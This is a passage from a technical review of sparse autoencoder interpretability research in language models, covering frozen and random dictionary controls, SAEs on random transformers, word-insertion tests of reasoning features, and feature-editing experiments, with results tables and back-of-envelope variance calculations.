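They trained all versions on 500 million tokens of web text. The table shows the results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features and about 160 active per token:

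| Version | Variance explained | Interpretability | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly frozen | 78.5% | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, directions drawn to match the activations' covariance | 57.0% | not given | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 43.0% | not given | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | not given | 0.64 | 0.64 |

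For the interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini describes a feature from the texts that activate it most. Another copy of the model then uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Probing measures how well a single feature identifies a concept such as a profession or a programming language. Chance is 0.5 on both tests. Editing measures whether changing features can make the model answer that Paris is in Japan while still answering that its residents speak French.

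The paper concludes that the restricted versions match fully trained SAEs, but its headline figures come from different versions. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, and the nearly frozen one scored 0.73 on editing.

Random directions can explain a good deal of variance even in pure noise. Take noise in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and 73,728 random directions. The 160 directions closest to a given activation have an average cosine of about 0.066 with it. Their sum extends $160\times0.066\approx10.6$ along the activation. The other components are unrelated, so they add up to only about $\sqrt{160}\approx12.6$. A suitable multiple of this sum explains

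$$\frac{10.6^2}{10.6^2+12.6^2}\approx41\%$$

of the activation's squared length. For Llama-3-8B, with 4,096 dimensions and 131,072 directions, the same calculation gives 30%. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoders with uniformly random directions explained 40–46% of the variance in Gemma and 27–29% in Llama, about what they would have explained in noise. The fully trained SAEs explained 85–89% and 80.5%. On reconstruction, then, training clearly finds structure in the activations.

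The nearly frozen version is a weaker control than its name suggests. Since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target, compared with only about 0.02 for two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that this dictionary has practically no chance of containing a given feature's exact direction, but a cosine of 0.6 is enough to learn a good deal about the feature. When they raised the required cosine with the random start to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a target, the variance explained fell to 69.1%, while probing and editing scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68.

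The probing results are a stronger challenge because a frozen random dictionary achieves most of the trained SAE's gain over chance. A good probing score for one feature is therefore weak evidence that training discovered a concept. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will correlate with almost any property encoded in the activations.

The editing test hardly distinguishes between dictionaries at some layers. One frozen decoder for Llama evidently failed to train, since it explained 0.0% of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so a restricted dictionary can match a trained one there with almost no information about the activations. The results at layer 12 are more informative, and the fully frozen decoders did clearly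 worse there.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Another control trains the SAE as usual but randomizes the language model. Heap and colleagues used it in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), which Korznikov and colleagues cite as evidence that SAEs find features even in transformers that have learned nothing.

A transformer with random weights still gives each vocabulary token its own vector and mixes in vectors from earlier tokens, so its activations, like a trained model's, have a word part and a context part. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for the word "casino", and a language model will describe that feature correctly. The regularity comes from the text and from giving a word the same vector each time it appears.

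Comparing a trained SAE with one whose dictionary is frozen tests whether the score depends on what the SAE learned, while comparing SAEs on trained and random transformers tests whether it depends on what the language model learned. Random transformers aren't a neutral baseline for every measurement, since activations can draw together faster in untrained models than in trained ones. A good comparison would match the trained and random transformers on average activation, variance and the share of variance due to the current word.

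### Inserting a few words

Features for more abstract behaviour may also depend on particular words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this for reasoning. They compared SAE activity on written-out reasoning with activity on general web text, and kept the 100 features with the largest difference for each model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into web text that contained no reasoning.

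In Gemma 3 and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, 45–90 of the 100 features became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations, a threshold that includes weak effects. Only 23–66 rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and used whichever had the strongest effect.

They suggest that sparsity itself favours words. Suppose an activation contains a cue of size 1 along one direction, such as the one for "wait", and a reasoning component of the same total size spread over 100 directions. The features match these directions exactly, and the penalty on strengths reduces each coordinate $h_i$ to

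$$z_i=\mathrm{sign}(h_i)\,\max(|h_i|-\lambda/2,\,0).$$

With a threshold $\lambda/2$ of 0.2, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8. The reasoning coordinates are typically about 0.1, so most become zero and only about 1% of their energy remains. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this model is simplified, but it shows how an SAE could drop distributed information and keep the word that accompanies it.

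In a harder test of the remaining features, Gemini 3 Pro had up to ten rounds to write texts without reasoning that were meant to activate a feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that were meant not to. None of the 248 features tested counted as a genuine reasoning feature. However, the study didn't run the procedure on a feature already known to represent something abstract, so it is hard to tell whether any feature could pass.

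A feature that responds to an inserted word might still detect more than that word. People often write "wait" just before correcting themselves, so a feature for self-correction might respond somewhat to the word anywhere. Comparing the feature's activity on inserted words with its activity on real corrections that begin with the same words could help distinguish these cases. Amplifying one of the features lowered Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, so that feature can affect the model's output. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that information about reasoning is distributed over many features, which a test of single features would miss.

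Inserting "wait" into a children's story would likewise show whether Ustaomeroglu and Qu's group for exploratory search is partly a word detector.

### Stricter tests of trained dictionaries

Artificial activations make it possible to count how many features an SAE finds. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors in 100 dimensions, each the sum of about 20 features out of 3,200. When all features were equally common, three of four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features; one found only three. By the calculation used for Gemma, random directions would explain a little over 60% here, so 67% is not good evidence that an SAE has found the features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the other types found 7–9%, mostly the common ones.

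It is difficult to name a best training method. TopK did best on artificial data, which contained no massive activations, but gave the least reproducible top features in several real models. Its advantage also didn't carry over to Gemma, where frozen versions of the TopK SAE remained competitive. A dictionary therefore has to pass several tests, and each may require different training.

On real activations, trained dictionaries outperform restricted versions more often than the paper's headline suggests. With three training runs per version, the trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Allowing five features per concept instead of one widened the gap at layer 12 of Gemma, where the trained SAE scored 0.85 and the best frozen one scored 0.80. Korznikov and colleagues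 describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

Delisle and Tan tested a precise change in behaviour, switching the model's preference between "is" and "are" by altering five of the 50 most important features. To count as a success, the preference had to switch as intended but stay the same when only a noun other than the subject had changed. With the original rankings, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded PC1-aligned features, it rose to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% respectively. In Gemma-2-2B it was about 64% with or without those features. Features matched between training runs gave the same success rates to within half a percentage point, so the features that recur also have much the same effect on the model.
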